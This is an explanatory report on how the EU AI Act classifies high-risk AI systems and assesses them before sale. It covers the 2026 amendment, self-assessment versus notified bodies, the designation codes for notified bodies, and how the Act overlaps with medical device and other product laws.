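# Assessing the cybersecurity and safety of AI systems before they are sold in the EU

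## Which AI systems must be assessed before they are sold in the EU?

The European Union treats some artificial intelligence systems as products whose makers must show that they are safe before selling them. The main law is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in force since 1 August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, requires a larger group of "high-risk" systems to be assessed before sale, and requires little or nothing of most other software. In July 2026, before the high-risk rules had begun to apply, EU legislators adjusted which systems count as high-risk and postponed the rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the 2026 amendment.

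Software that flags suspected tumours on X-ray images for a radiologist to look at is high-risk, and so is a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs. They are high-risk for different reasons, which determine who checks them. An independent body checks the X-ray software, while the maker checks the CV tool.

### How the EU regulates products

The AI Act borrows its method from older EU laws on goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. The law on gas appliances, for example, sets essential requirements, which are goals with little technical detail. One is that a boiler's fumes must not contain harmful concentrations of dangerous substances. European standards bodies then supply the detail, such as a limit for carbon monoxide and a way to measure it. A standard they write to support a law, at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive, is called a harmonised standard.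 Following it is voluntary, but once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a manufacturer who follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume the boiler meets the requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer who chooses another solution must prove in some other way that the boiler meets those requirements.

Before selling a boiler, the manufacturer goes through a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows that a product meets the legal requirements. For riskier products, the assessment involves a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the task. The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking, and may sell the boiler anywhere in the EU. National market surveillance authorities check products already on sale, ask to see the manufacturer's file of designs and test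 results, and can order a product off the market. The Blue Guide, the Commission's 2022 handbook on product rules, warns against confusing these later checks with the assessment before sale and says both are necessary.

That passage reappears in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the most detailed official explanation of which AI systems are high-risk. The Commission acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They date from May 2026, two months before the amendment became law, so some of their reasoning is based on the old wording.

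Under the AI Act, the provider takes the role of the manufacturer. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge. Companies outside the EU are also included, under Article 2 of the amended Act as shown in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority for non-private purposes, such as a hospital that runs X-ray software or an employer that uses AI to rank applicants.

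The provider's duties under the Act apply when it places an AI system on the market or puts it into service. Placing on the market means making a system available in the EU for the first time. Putting into service means supplying a system to a deployer for first use, or starting to use it oneself, for its intended purpose. A bank that builds a CV-ranking tool for its own personnel department therefore has to assess the tool, even though it doesn't sell it. A firm that repurposes a general chatbot to rank CVs also becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

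### AI in products that already need an outside check

Under Article 6(1) of the Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. The product must also require a conformity assessment by a third party. The goods covered by these laws include toys, lifts, radio equipment, pressure equipment, gas appliances and medical devices. Annex I also has a second group of laws, including those on cars, aircraft and machinery, for which the Act's requirements take effect only through the sectoral law. Machinery was originally in the first group, and the 2026 amendment moved it to the second.

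The provider sells the X-ray software as a separate product for a medical purpose, so it is a medical device under Regulation (EU) 2017/745, one of the laws listed in Annex I. Under that regulation's classification rules, a notified body must usually assess software that informs diagnosis. The software is therefore high-risk, regardless of whether it is a safety component of another product.

Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it applies harmonised standards to all the relevant requirements. In the European Commission's reading, the AI system still meets the outside-body condition and is high-risk, because the manufacturer's choice of procedure does not determine the risk class. Recital 20 of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in the amendment's text shortly before publication, preserves the option to skip the notified body for a product that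 contains high-risk AI.

Most of the argument over Article 6(1) has been about AI that forms one part of a larger product. Under the amended Article 3(14), a safety component is a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. The legislators added a gloss on the first half: a part performs a safety function where its "intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks" to persons or property. They also inserted three paragraphs into Article 6:

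- Article 6(1a) excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.
- Article 6(1b) overrides that exclusion for any AI system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.
- Article 6(1c) deals with products that need an outside check solely because of other risks, such as radio interference that harms nobody's health. Such a product does not meet the second condition of Article 6(1).

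Two home heating functions from the Commission's draft illustrate which AI systems count as safety components. An AI system that tunes the combustion in a household gas appliance to save fuel is meant to improve efficiency, so it performs no safety function and would not qualify under Article 6(1a) alone. But if the appliance's design means that a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide, a fire or an explosion, the system is a safety component under Article 6(1b). It is also high-risk, because gas appliances already need a notified body's involvement. An AI system that learns when the household is at home and sets the heating schedule accordingly is not a safety component, because a failure would only leave the rooms cold or raise the bill.

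The change probably has only a modest effect, although a notice of the political deal in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* presented it as a narrowing of the term. The Commission's May draft already contained the same test of a safety function, and the half of the definition based on failure, which covers the combustion controller, remains. That half is also harder for a provider to avoid, because a provider largely controls how its sales material describes the system's purpose, while whether a malfunction can fill a kitchen with carbon monoxide depends on the engineering. The Commission's draft points to the system's architecture and failure modes as evidence, and adds that the danger must be more than a theoretical possibility.

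Article 3(14) covers danger to property, while Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. This leaves it unclear how to classify an optimisation function whose failure could endanger only property, for example by flooding an empty cellar.

### Uses that are high-risk wherever they occur

Under Article 6(2), an AI system is high-risk if its provider intends it for one of the specific uses listed in Annex III. These uses fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. The concern is often harm to a person's rights or prospects rather than physical injury, and older product law rarely had to deal with such harm. For example, a CV-ranking tool can keep someone out of work for reasons nobody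 can reconstruct.

CV-sorting software is clearly high-risk, and the European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, lists it as an example. *Employment Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, reports that the Commission's draft guidelines also treat tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates as high-risk, and count freelancers and platform workers among the people protected. However, Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm, lists a checker that flags potentially discriminatory words in job advertisements among the Commission's examples of systems that are exempt or not high-risk.

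Article 6(3) exempts a system that falls under an Annex III heading from high-risk classification if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. The system must do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of completed human work, detect patterns in earlier decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepare for someone else's assessment. The Act's recitals give the example of software that spots duplicates among a large number of applications. The Commission reads "improve" strictly. According to Slaughter and May's *A look at the Annex 1 and 3 EU AI Act guidelines*, a system may refine what a person has produced but may not propose a substantially different outcome.

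The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's personal characteristics, and gives performance at work as an example. A tool probably cannot rank applicants without doing that, so the CV-ranking tool stays high-risk even if a recruiter reads every file afterwards.

A provider who claims the Article 6(3) exemption must write down its reasoning before sale, register the system in a public EU database, and give the reasoning to a national authority on request. The European Union kept these duties in the 2026 amendment but shortened the database entry. Nobody outside the company has to examine the reasoning before sale, so a mistaken or self-serving claim will come to light only if an authority looks for it. Authorities can at least use the database to find systems to check.

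### What a high-risk system has to satisfy

For high-risk systems that fall directly under the Act, Articles 9 to 15 play the part that essential requirements play for a boiler. The legislators aimed them at weaknesses peculiar to AI, which recital 37 of the amendment lists as bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. The provider must:

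- run a risk management process throughout the system's life (Article 9);
- train, validate and test the system on data that meet quality criteria, and examine those data for bias (Article 10);
- draw up technical documentation that shows how the system complies (Article 11);
- build the system so that it logs events automatically (Article 12);
- give deployers the information they need to interpret and use its output (Article 13);
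- design it so that people can oversee it in use and intervene or stop it (Article 14);
- achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and maintain it (Article 15).

Robustness here means continuing to perform when inputs or conditions differ from those expected. Apart from some detail about data and documents, the list contains no numbers. Article 15 does not set how many tumours the X-ray software may miss. The Act relies on standards and the provider's own analysis to define "appropriate" in terms a tester can measure.

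### What goes on sale without an assessment

Most AI systems fall into neither high-risk class, and their providers may sell them without any conformity assessment under the Act. This group includes most chatbots, spam filters, music recommendations in a connected toy, and most AI in washing machines and televisions. Article 50 requires chatbot providers to make sure that people know they are dealing with a machine, and providers of systems that generate text, images or sound must mark the output as artificial. However, the Act does not require anyone to check before sale that a chatbot is accurate, secure or easy to supervise. A separate chapter on general-purpose AI models imposes duties on the developers of the large models underlying chatbots, but it does not require a conformity assessment either. Another law may still require a check of the same product, in particular the Cyber Resilience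 Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, which sets cybersecurity requirements for hardware and software.

No assessment can make a prohibited practice legal. The Commission counts nine such practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The newest prohibition, which has applied since 2 December 2026, covers systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

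Chatbots avoid the high-risk rules only if their providers market them carefully. A system's classification depends on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, if a provider presents a system as suitable for a broad range of tasks and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of the intended purpose and the system is high-risk. Forbidding the ranking of job applicants in the terms of service does not change this if the sales page shows a recruiter using the system to rank them. If the final guidelines keep this reading, many sellers of general office assistants would have to rewrite their marketing or assess their product.

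### The dates, and the dispute over the delay

None of the high-risk requirements applies yet. Providers of Annex III systems, such as the CV-ranking tool, must comply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than originally planned. For AI covered by Article 6(1) and Annex I, such as the X-ray software, the date is 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The amendment that postponed these dates entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III requirements would have begun to apply.

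They gave two main reasons for the postponement: the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities and assessment arrangements that the system depends on. The standards were indeed late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025, and by October 2026 only one of the requested standards, on quality management, had appeared. Because standards are voluntary, companies could still comply without them, but compliance was more expensive and less certain. The European Union argued for the postponement on those grounds, warning of a significant rise in implementation costs.

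Pressure against weakening the Act further has continued since the amendment passed. In late November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement. The delay reduces protection, despite the legislators' assurance that it would not, and it affects job applicants more than patients. The X-ray software already needs a notified body's approval under medical device law, so patients have some protection in the meantime. No older product law requires the provider of a CV-ranking tool to prove anything before selling it. Job applicants can invoke discrimination and data protection law, but usually only after the tool has ranked them. The delay also lets more systems reach the market before the rules apply, and most of those stay exempt until their design changes significantly.

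The new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready by then. In recital 40, the legislators only urge the Commission to have the supporting material ready in time. If the standards are late again, the provider of a CV-ranking tool will have to comply in December 2027 without them, which the delay was meant to prevent.

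## Who carries out the assessment, and how does it run?

The late harmonised standards affect who carries out some assessments, as well as cost. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, providers of some products may be free to check their own systems if they can follow harmonised standards in full, but have to go to a notified body if those standards don't exist. The provider of a CV-ranking tool checks its own system whether or not any standards are ready.

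### The routes under Article 43

For seven of the eight Annex III areas, from critical infrastructure to the courts, the provider assesses its own system under Annex VI of the Act. This procedure, called internal control, involves no notified body. It applies to the CV-ranking tool.

Biometrics, the remaining area, covers remote identification, the sorting of people by sensitive characteristics, and emotion recognition. Providers of these systems may choose between internal control and a notified body only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are technical rules the Commission adopts when suitable standards are missing. Under *Article 43*, a provider must use a notified body if neither exists, if it applies a standard only in part, or if it disregards available common specifications. The one finished standard covers quality management under Article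 17, but not the technical requirements in Articles 8 to 15. If no other standards or common specifications are ready before December 2027, every provider of a high-risk biometric system will need a notified body. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

Products under the first group of Annex I laws follow the procedure in the law that already governs them. The X-ray software therefore goes through the medical device procedure, and the notified body checks it against the AI Act's technical requirements in the same assessment. The EU rewrote the relevant paragraph, Article 43(3), in the 2026 amendment.

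The amended Act lets the manufacturer of an Annex I system skip the notified body on two conditions, although some summaries state that every such system must pass an outside check. The product law must allow manufacturers to skip the notified body by following harmonised standards, and the manufacturer must also have applied standards or common specifications that cover every requirement in Articles 8 to 15. Nobody can use this option today, because the standards and specifications do not yet cover every requirement. Makers of toys and some boats might be able to use it later. The provider of the X-ray software will not, because medical device law offers no such option for software of its kind.

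| System | Procedure | When can the provider do without a notified body? |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III areas other than biometrics (the CV-ranking tool) | Internal control, Annex VI | Always |
| Biometrics | Annex VI or Annex VII | Only with standards or common specifications applied in full |
| Products under the first group of Annex I laws (the X-ray software) | The product law's own procedure, with parts of Annex VII | Only if the product law allows it and standards or common specifications cover every AI Act requirement |
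| Systems in both Annex I and Annex III | The product law's own procedure | As for other Annex I products |

The thoroughness of the outside check used to depend heavily on which product law applied. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) matched the product categories in the Annex I laws to the procedures open to them. All four work for Germany's national accreditation body, which checks the competence of certifiers and laboratories. Most of the laws use procedures drawn from eight standard modules, lettered A to H. In Module A, the manufacturer carries out the whole assessment itself. In Module B, a notified body examines a product's design, and in Module F, it checks finished goods against that design. In Module H, the notified body audits the manufacturer's quality management system, the written procedures by which a company designs,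 tests and monitors its products.

Many product categories can reach the market without such an audit, and under the original AI Act, including an AI component did not change that. Jacobs and colleagues consider this inadequate. A single inspection reveals little about a system that keeps learning or whose workings nobody can fully follow, so much depends on how the company responds when the system's behaviour changes. The Commission's proposal for the amendment added the audit but dropped the examination of the AI system's file. Under Module H, a company could then have had its procedures audited without anyone outside the company examining the AI.

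The final Article 43(3) requires the notified body to audit the quality management system, keep it under surveillance and examine the technical documentation. Manufacturers whose product law never required an audit will notice the change most. For example, a boiler maker that uses AI to control combustion now faces an audit that a competitor with a conventional controller may avoid.

These extra steps are tasks for a notified body, but Article 43(3), as drafted, applies them to all Annex I systems, including those whose manufacturers may lawfully do without one. The sensible reading is that the steps do not apply when no notified body is involved, since recital 20 treats the standards-based option as a complete procedure.

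### Following the file

The two providers in the running examples prepare much the same file. They start with risk management. The X-ray provider has to identify foreseeable ways its software could harm patients, such as missing small tumours or working badly on images from an older machine. The CV-tool provider also has to consider risks to applicants' rights, such as the tool ranking women lower for jobs that men have mostly held. Each provider then reduces the risks, if possible by changing the design, and tests the system against measures and thresholds it set in advance.

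The results go into the technical documentation, whose contents Annex IV prescribes. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act shows that the amendment does not change that annex. The documentation describes the system's purpose, architecture and training data, including where the data came from and how people labelled them. It also covers the measures for human oversight and cybersecurity, and gives the system's accuracy for the particular groups of people on whom the provider intends it to be used. Responsible staff must date and sign the test reports. The provider also lists the harmonised standards it applied, or explains in detail how it met the requirements without them. Smaller companies may fill in a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

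Another set of documents describes the company's quality management system, which under Article 17 must also cover data management and incident reporting. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, a note by the law firm CMS, explains how the October 2025 draft of the quality management standard turns these duties into controls that a company can put in place and an auditor can check.

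From here the examples part ways. For the CV-ranking tool, the provider examines its own work. Standard Intelligence's *Internal assessment*, a compliance guide, sets out the three checks in Annex VI:

- The quality management system complies with Article 17.
- The information in the technical documentation shows that the system meets the technical requirements.
- The way the company designed the system, and the way it will monitor it after sale, match what the documentation describes.

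The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) breaks the assessment down into questions, such as whether a risk management system is in place and whether the AI system was trained on high-quality datasets. Annex VI does not require the people who answer these questions to be independent of the developers. The provider does not send its conclusions to anyone, but it must keep the file for ten years and show it to an authority on request.

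The X-ray software goes to a notified body. Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the body assesses the provider's quality management system and the technical documentation. The provider submits documents on both and declares that it has not filed the same application with another notified body. This rule discourages providers from applying to several bodies in search of a lenient one.

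Annex VII gives the notified body access in stages. The body first reads the documentation and, where relevant, gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, remotely if need be. It may ask for more evidence or tests, and it must run adequate tests of its own if the provider's do not satisfy it. It can get access to the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after exhausting all other reasonable means. This order is workable for the X-ray software, because an examiner can learn a lot by running the software on new images. It suits a security examiner less well, because some weaknesses, such as a hidden trigger planted during training, may be very hard to find without examining the model's internals.

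If the training data fail the requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. If the X-ray software passes, the notified body does not issue a separate AI certificate, because Article 43(3) leaves out the passages of Annex VII on that certificate. The body instead uses its findings in the medical device decision. A biometric system assessed under all of Annex VII does get an AI certificate, valid for up to four years.

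Both providers then sign an EU declaration of conformity, taking legal responsibility for their systems. The X-ray provider needs only one declaration to cover both the AI Act and medical device law. Each provider then adds the CE marking, in digital form if it supplies the system only digitally. The notified body's identification number appears beside the marking on the X-ray software. The marking on the CV-ranking tool means only that the provider has found its own product compliant, though an employer who knows the mark from electrical goods may think it means more.

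The CV-tool provider must also register itself and the system in the public EU database. The entry includes the declaration and the instructions for use, without the test results, so a rejected applicant can find out that the tool exists and what it is for, but not how it performed in testing. The registration duty applies to Annex III systems, so the X-ray software is exempt.

After the software goes on sale, the notified body audits the X-ray company periodically and may test the software again. Nobody regularly audits the CV-tool provider, which monitors its product alone unless an authority decides to investigate.

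### Turning the articles into checks

Whoever examines the file has to decide what evidence would satisfy each article. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, began by counting the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. The team, from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, split the text at every numbered point and then at every "shall", "must" or "may", which produced 111 candidate requirements. They removed Article 8, which only introduces the others, and then permissions, rules addressed to the Commission or notified bodies, and phrases that only introduce a list, which left 87 requirements.

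Four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering and research sorted the 87 requirements into those that address a risk specific to AI, those that call for running a process, and those that call for producing a document. Each vote counted for 0.33, 0.66 or 1, depending on how confident the rater was, and each requirement went into the category with the highest total.

| Category | Requirements | Share |
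|---|---|---|
| Risk specific to AI | 27 | 31% |
| Process | 40 | 46% |
| Documentation | 20 | 23% |

The raters classified all 18 requirements in Article 9, on risk management, as process requirements. The AI-specific requirements are concentrated in Article 10 on data (11 of 19), Article 14 on human oversight (8 of 12) and Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (6 of 8). Two researchers then identified 40 distinct sources of risk from the raters' notes. These include inaccurate data labels, automation bias (people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output) and data poisoning (an attack that manipulates a model's training data). The list omits some familiar problems, such as the drift that occurs when real-world conditions no longer match the training data. Providers must still address them, because Article 9 covers all foreseeable risks.

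The proportions are only a rough guide to what the Act emphasizes. The method gives the duty to print the provider's contact details the same weight as the duty to withstand cyberattacks. The raters, all from the same institution, agreed least on which requirements concern AI-specific risk. The list also needs updating, because three of the 40 risk sources, all about sensitive personal data, come from Article 10(5), which the 2026 amendment deleted. The safeguards remain in a new Article 4a.

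*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) pairs the Act's requirements with ways of checking them. The researchers, from institutes in Luxembourg and Sweden, grouped the Act's obligations under eleven headings. Seven come from the ethics guidelines of an earlier EU expert group, and the other four are quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. The researchers split each heading into smaller requirements and matched these with assessment methods drawn from standards, an auditing manual and the scientific literature. Each method is either a control, which examines how an organisation works, or a test, which measures how the system behaves. The mapping also records whether a method applies to the data, the model, the company's processes or the final product.

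Five of the seven methods under robustness are tests, including stress testing, deliberate fault injection and simulated attacks. All seven methods under human oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over at any time. A stop function that no radiologist ever uses would pass these controls. Even the tests have no pass mark. An examiner checks stress testing, for instance, by finding out whether the provider has exposed the system to extreme loads. An examiner could complete the whole list for the X-ray software and still not know whether it misses too many tumours.

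Buscemi and colleagues present the mapping as a shared reference and expect others to adapt it to particular sectors. More official guidance may come from a draft standard, prEN 18285. According to the German certifier VDE, it will set out the phases of an assessment and the types of evidence needed for each requirement.

### How an organisation becomes a notified body

A testing company applies to the notifying authority of its own country. The authority checks that the company is independent of the providers it will assess, sells them no consultancy, and has permanent access to staff who know the relevant kinds of AI. Most applicants prove their competence through accreditation. Jacobs and colleagues report that, for work under Annex VII, Europe's accreditation bodies favour the standard for product certifiers over the one for management auditors, because Annex VII goes beyond an audit.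 The country then tells the Commission and the other member states that it has verified and designated the body. Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification* explains that the word "notified" refers to this communication. The Commission and the other member states have two weeks to object if the file contains an accreditation certificate, and two months if it does not.

A notified body may assess only the kinds of system for which its country has designated it. Annex XIV, which the European Union added to the Act in 2026, defines these kinds with a list of codes.

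| Code | What it covers |
|---|---|
| AIP 0102 to 0112 | AI in products, with one code for each law in the first group of Annex I |
| AIB 0201 to 0203 | Remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation, emotion recognition |
| AIH 0101 | Rule-based and expert systems, search and optimisation |
| AIH 0201 to 0205 | Machine learning on structured data, signals and audio, text, or images and video, and systems that learn from their environment |
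| AIH 0301 | Generative AI, including systems built on general-purpose models |
| AIH 0401 | Other emerging technologies, including agentic AI |

A body needs one code for the product or use and another for the technology. To assess the X-ray software, it would need AIP 0111, for medical devices, and AIH 0204, for images. Agentic AI, which carries out tasks through a series of its own actions, is harder to classify. It is listed under AIH 0401, which is for technologies that no other code covers. But an agent that runs on a general-purpose model also fits AIH 0301, so a cautious body would apply for both AIH codes.

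The list has no code for recruitment or any other Annex III area except biometrics. A CV-tool provider that wanted a notified body's approval, perhaps to reassure customers, could not get it under the Act. It could pay for a private audit, but the audit would have no legal effect.

Bodies that already assess medical devices, toys or other Annex I products can submit a single application for designation under both their product law and the AI Act, if the product law provides for it. Under Article 43(3), they may also check the AI requirements under their existing notification if it covered their independence, competence and AI expertise. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, eighteen months after the amendment took effect.

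The legislators were less clear about what happens after that date. Recital 18 describes the interim power as lasting eighteen months, whereas Article 43(3) sets only a deadline for applying. If the recital is right, the power will expire six months before the rules for Annex I products begin to apply on 2 August 2028, which would make it almost useless. However, only the article is binding, and its wording probably allows a body that applies in time to continue while it waits for a decision.

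It is unclear how many bodies member states have designated. The European Commission's *Article 35* confirms that the Commission must publish a list of them and keep it up to date. The signs point to a slow start. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that a week before the August 2025 deadline, some member states had still not formally designated their national authorities. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some countries are behind in appointing the authorities that approve notified bodies for AI medical devices, and warns of possible bottlenecks.

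### The AI Office's part before sale

The AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, is responsible for the assessment of a small number of systems. Under the new Article 75(1e), these are the systems that the office supervises and for which Article 43 requires an outside check. The office supervises systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's developer or another company in the same corporate group, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

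Few systems meet both conditions. The AI Office's authority over model developers' own systems excludes Annex I products, so a developer that makes X-ray software still goes to an ordinary notified body. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones ever need an outside check. A typical case might be a model developer that sells call centres a tool for detecting customers' emotions while no complete standards exist. If the same company sold a CV-ranking tool, the AI Office would supervise it on the market, but the company would carry out the assessment itself.

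The European Union requires the Commission to entrust the testing to notified bodies, rather than have the office do it. These bodies act on the Commission's behalf, and it can remove them from the task immediately if they perform badly. The provider pays the notified body directly. This arrangement gives the Commission more control over the assessor, but it relies on the same limited supply of notified bodies.

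### Is self-assessment good enough?

In recital 125 of the original Act, the legislators defended internal control on the grounds that existing certifiers have experience in product safety, while stand-alone AI poses different kinds of risk. They therefore wanted outside assessment to stay limited, at least in an initial phase. This is a fair point about CV-ranking tools, because a company that has spent decades testing boilers has no obvious skill in detecting discrimination.

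Cost is a weaker argument. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. The figures came from a supporting study led by the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, which also estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain. These estimates were made before the final text or any standard existed, and notified bodies may well charge more. Even so, the quality management system is by far the largest cost, and Article 17 also requires it of providers who assess themselves.

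Outside assessment has missed serious fraud before. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had approved the company's quality system and visited it eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, without inspecting the implants or the business records. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, and in 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's records, and had to act only once it had evidence that a device might not comply.

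The case shows the risk of audits that check only paperwork, which Jacobs and colleagues also feared under the Commission's proposal. Annex VII is stronger, because the notified body examines each system's file and can demand data and tests. But two of the old weaknesses remain. A notified body has to run its own tests only if the provider's tests fail to satisfy it, and the company being assessed pays for the assessment. Relying on product laws also leaves a gap. Medical device law exempts most custom-made devices from outside assessment, even in high-risk categories, so AI in those devices falls outside the high-risk rules altogether. Jacobs and colleagues call for an urgent correction, but the 2026 amendment did not make one.

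None of this makes self-assessment safer. Under internal control, the company that profits from the sale also sets the thresholds, runs the tests and judges the results. Jacobs and colleagues add that Annex VI involves a single check of the quality management system and no later surveillance, even though an AI system can become more biased with use. Their employer accredits certifiers, so it has a stake in outside assessment, but the omission is clear from the Act's text. The harm is also harder to spot than a ruptured implant, because job applicants whom a hiring tool unfairly ranks last will seldom learn why nobody called them.

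The two procedures cannot be compared directly yet, because no provider has had to complete either. Evidence from product law suggests that an outside check of the CV-ranking tool would be worthwhile only if the assessor tested the tool itself and understood discrimination. Few notified bodies could do both today. Article 43(6) lets the Commission move the assessment of any Annex III system to notified bodies by delegated act, without new legislation, after considering how well internal control works and whether the bodies have the capacity. To judge how well internal control works, the Commission will need market surveillance authorities to examine providers' files and test their systems, because the procedure produces no public results.

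## How do the AI rules fit with existing product safety law?

The X-ray software must meet both the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act. An AI system that applies a car's emergency brakes must meet only vehicle law, although the AI Act also classes it as high-risk. The difference comes from Annex I of the Act, which sorts older product laws into two lists.

### The two lists in Annex I

The eleven laws in Section A cover toys, recreational craft, lifts, equipment for explosive atmospheres, radio equipment, pressure equipment, cableways, personal protective equipment, gas appliances, medical devices, and in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples such as blood). They all work in the same way as the AI Act, so the Act's requirements apply directly, alongside each law's own requirements.

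Section B covers cars, motorcycles, farm vehicles, ships' equipment, railways, civil aviation and, since July 2026, machinery. Apart from machinery law, these laws mostly work differently. For instance, a public authority approves a type of car or aircraft against detailed technical rules, many of them agreed internationally. Article 2(2) of the AI Act therefore exempts high-risk AI in these products from almost all of the Act. The parts that still apply are the classification rule in Article 6(1), a new Article 60a under which member states may allow trials in real-world conditions, and Articles 102 to 112, most of which amend the sectoral laws.

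Those amendments require the Commission to take the AI Act's technical requirements into account when it writes detailed rules on AI safety components under, for example, vehicle law. They set no deadline for these rules. The European Union says only, in recital 27 of the 2026 amendment, that the sectoral acts will incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course". The original AI Act also mistakenly omitted parts of aviation law, so the 2026 amendment adds the same instruction to seven more articles of that law. Until the Commission writes the rules, the maker of the braking system has to meet only the existing requirements of vehicle law.

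### The X-ray software under both laws

Medical device law mainly requires that a product's clinical benefit outweigh its risks. The provider of the X-ray software has to show that the image features the software flags are associated with tumours, that it detects them reliably, and that the results help in treating the intended patients. The AI Act's requirements deal more with how the system came to behave as it does and whether people can control it.

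| Matter | Medical Device Regulation | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Do the benefits outweigh the remaining risks to patients and users? | Are the remaining risks to health, safety and fundamental rights acceptable? |
| Performance | Does clinical evidence show that the software works for its intended patients? | Is the accuracy appropriate, and what is it for particular groups of people? |
| Data | Is the clinical evidence sound and sufficient? | Are the training, validation and test data representative, and has the provider examined them for bias? |
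| Use | Does the design limit mistakes by users? | Can a radiologist understand, override and stop the system, and stay alert to automation bias? |
| Security | Does the software resist unauthorised access? | Does it also resist attacks on the model, such as poisoned training data? |
| Records | Can the manufacturer document how it designed and tested the software? | Does the system also log events automatically while in use? |
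| After sale | Does the manufacturer monitor safety and report serious incidents? | Does the system still meet the Act's requirements? |

The AI rules and medical device rules overlap most on risk, performance and monitoring after sale. Suppose the provider trained the software mostly on images from new machines at one hospital. A good clinical study would test it on images from several hospitals, record the type of machine and the patient's age and sex, and compare how radiologists perform with and without the software. A device assessor could use the results to judge the clinical benefit, and an AI assessor could use them to check whether the software performs badly for some groups of patients and whether radiologists accept false alarms too readily.

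The legislators have removed most of the duplication in incident reporting. Article 73(10) of the AI Act limits reports about medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights law, because manufacturers already report deaths and injuries under device law.

Other differences remain even if the provider combines its studies. Device law lets the provider weigh benefits against risks, whereas Article 9 of the AI Act requires residual risk to be acceptable and doesn't mention benefits. Software that finds more tumours overall but misses more in a small group of patients might therefore pass the device test but still raise a discrimination problem under the AI Act. Article 26 of the Act also requires the hospital to assign oversight to trained staff and to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Device law deals mainly with the manufacturer and contains few rules on how a hospital supervises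 software.

### The tools against duplication

Three provisions of the AI Act let the provider do overlapping work once. Under Article 8(2), it may integrate the Act's testing, reporting and documentation into the procedures that a Section A law already requires. Article 9(10) lets it combine the two risk management processes, and Article 17(3) lets it add the AI elements to an existing quality management system. Article 11(2), by contrast, requires a single set of technical documentation.

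For the X-ray provider, this means one risk file that lists "misses tumours on images from older machines" once, along with its clinical consequences and its origin in the training data. The provider has less paperwork, but every AI Act requirement still applies, including the requirement to examine its data for bias.

The savings depend on how notified bodies interpret these provisions. One body might accept a chapter on data in the existing device file, while another might ask for a separate document. The Commission must publish guidelines on all three provisions by 1 August 2027. It must also ask the standards bodies for standards that help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and a sectoral law together.

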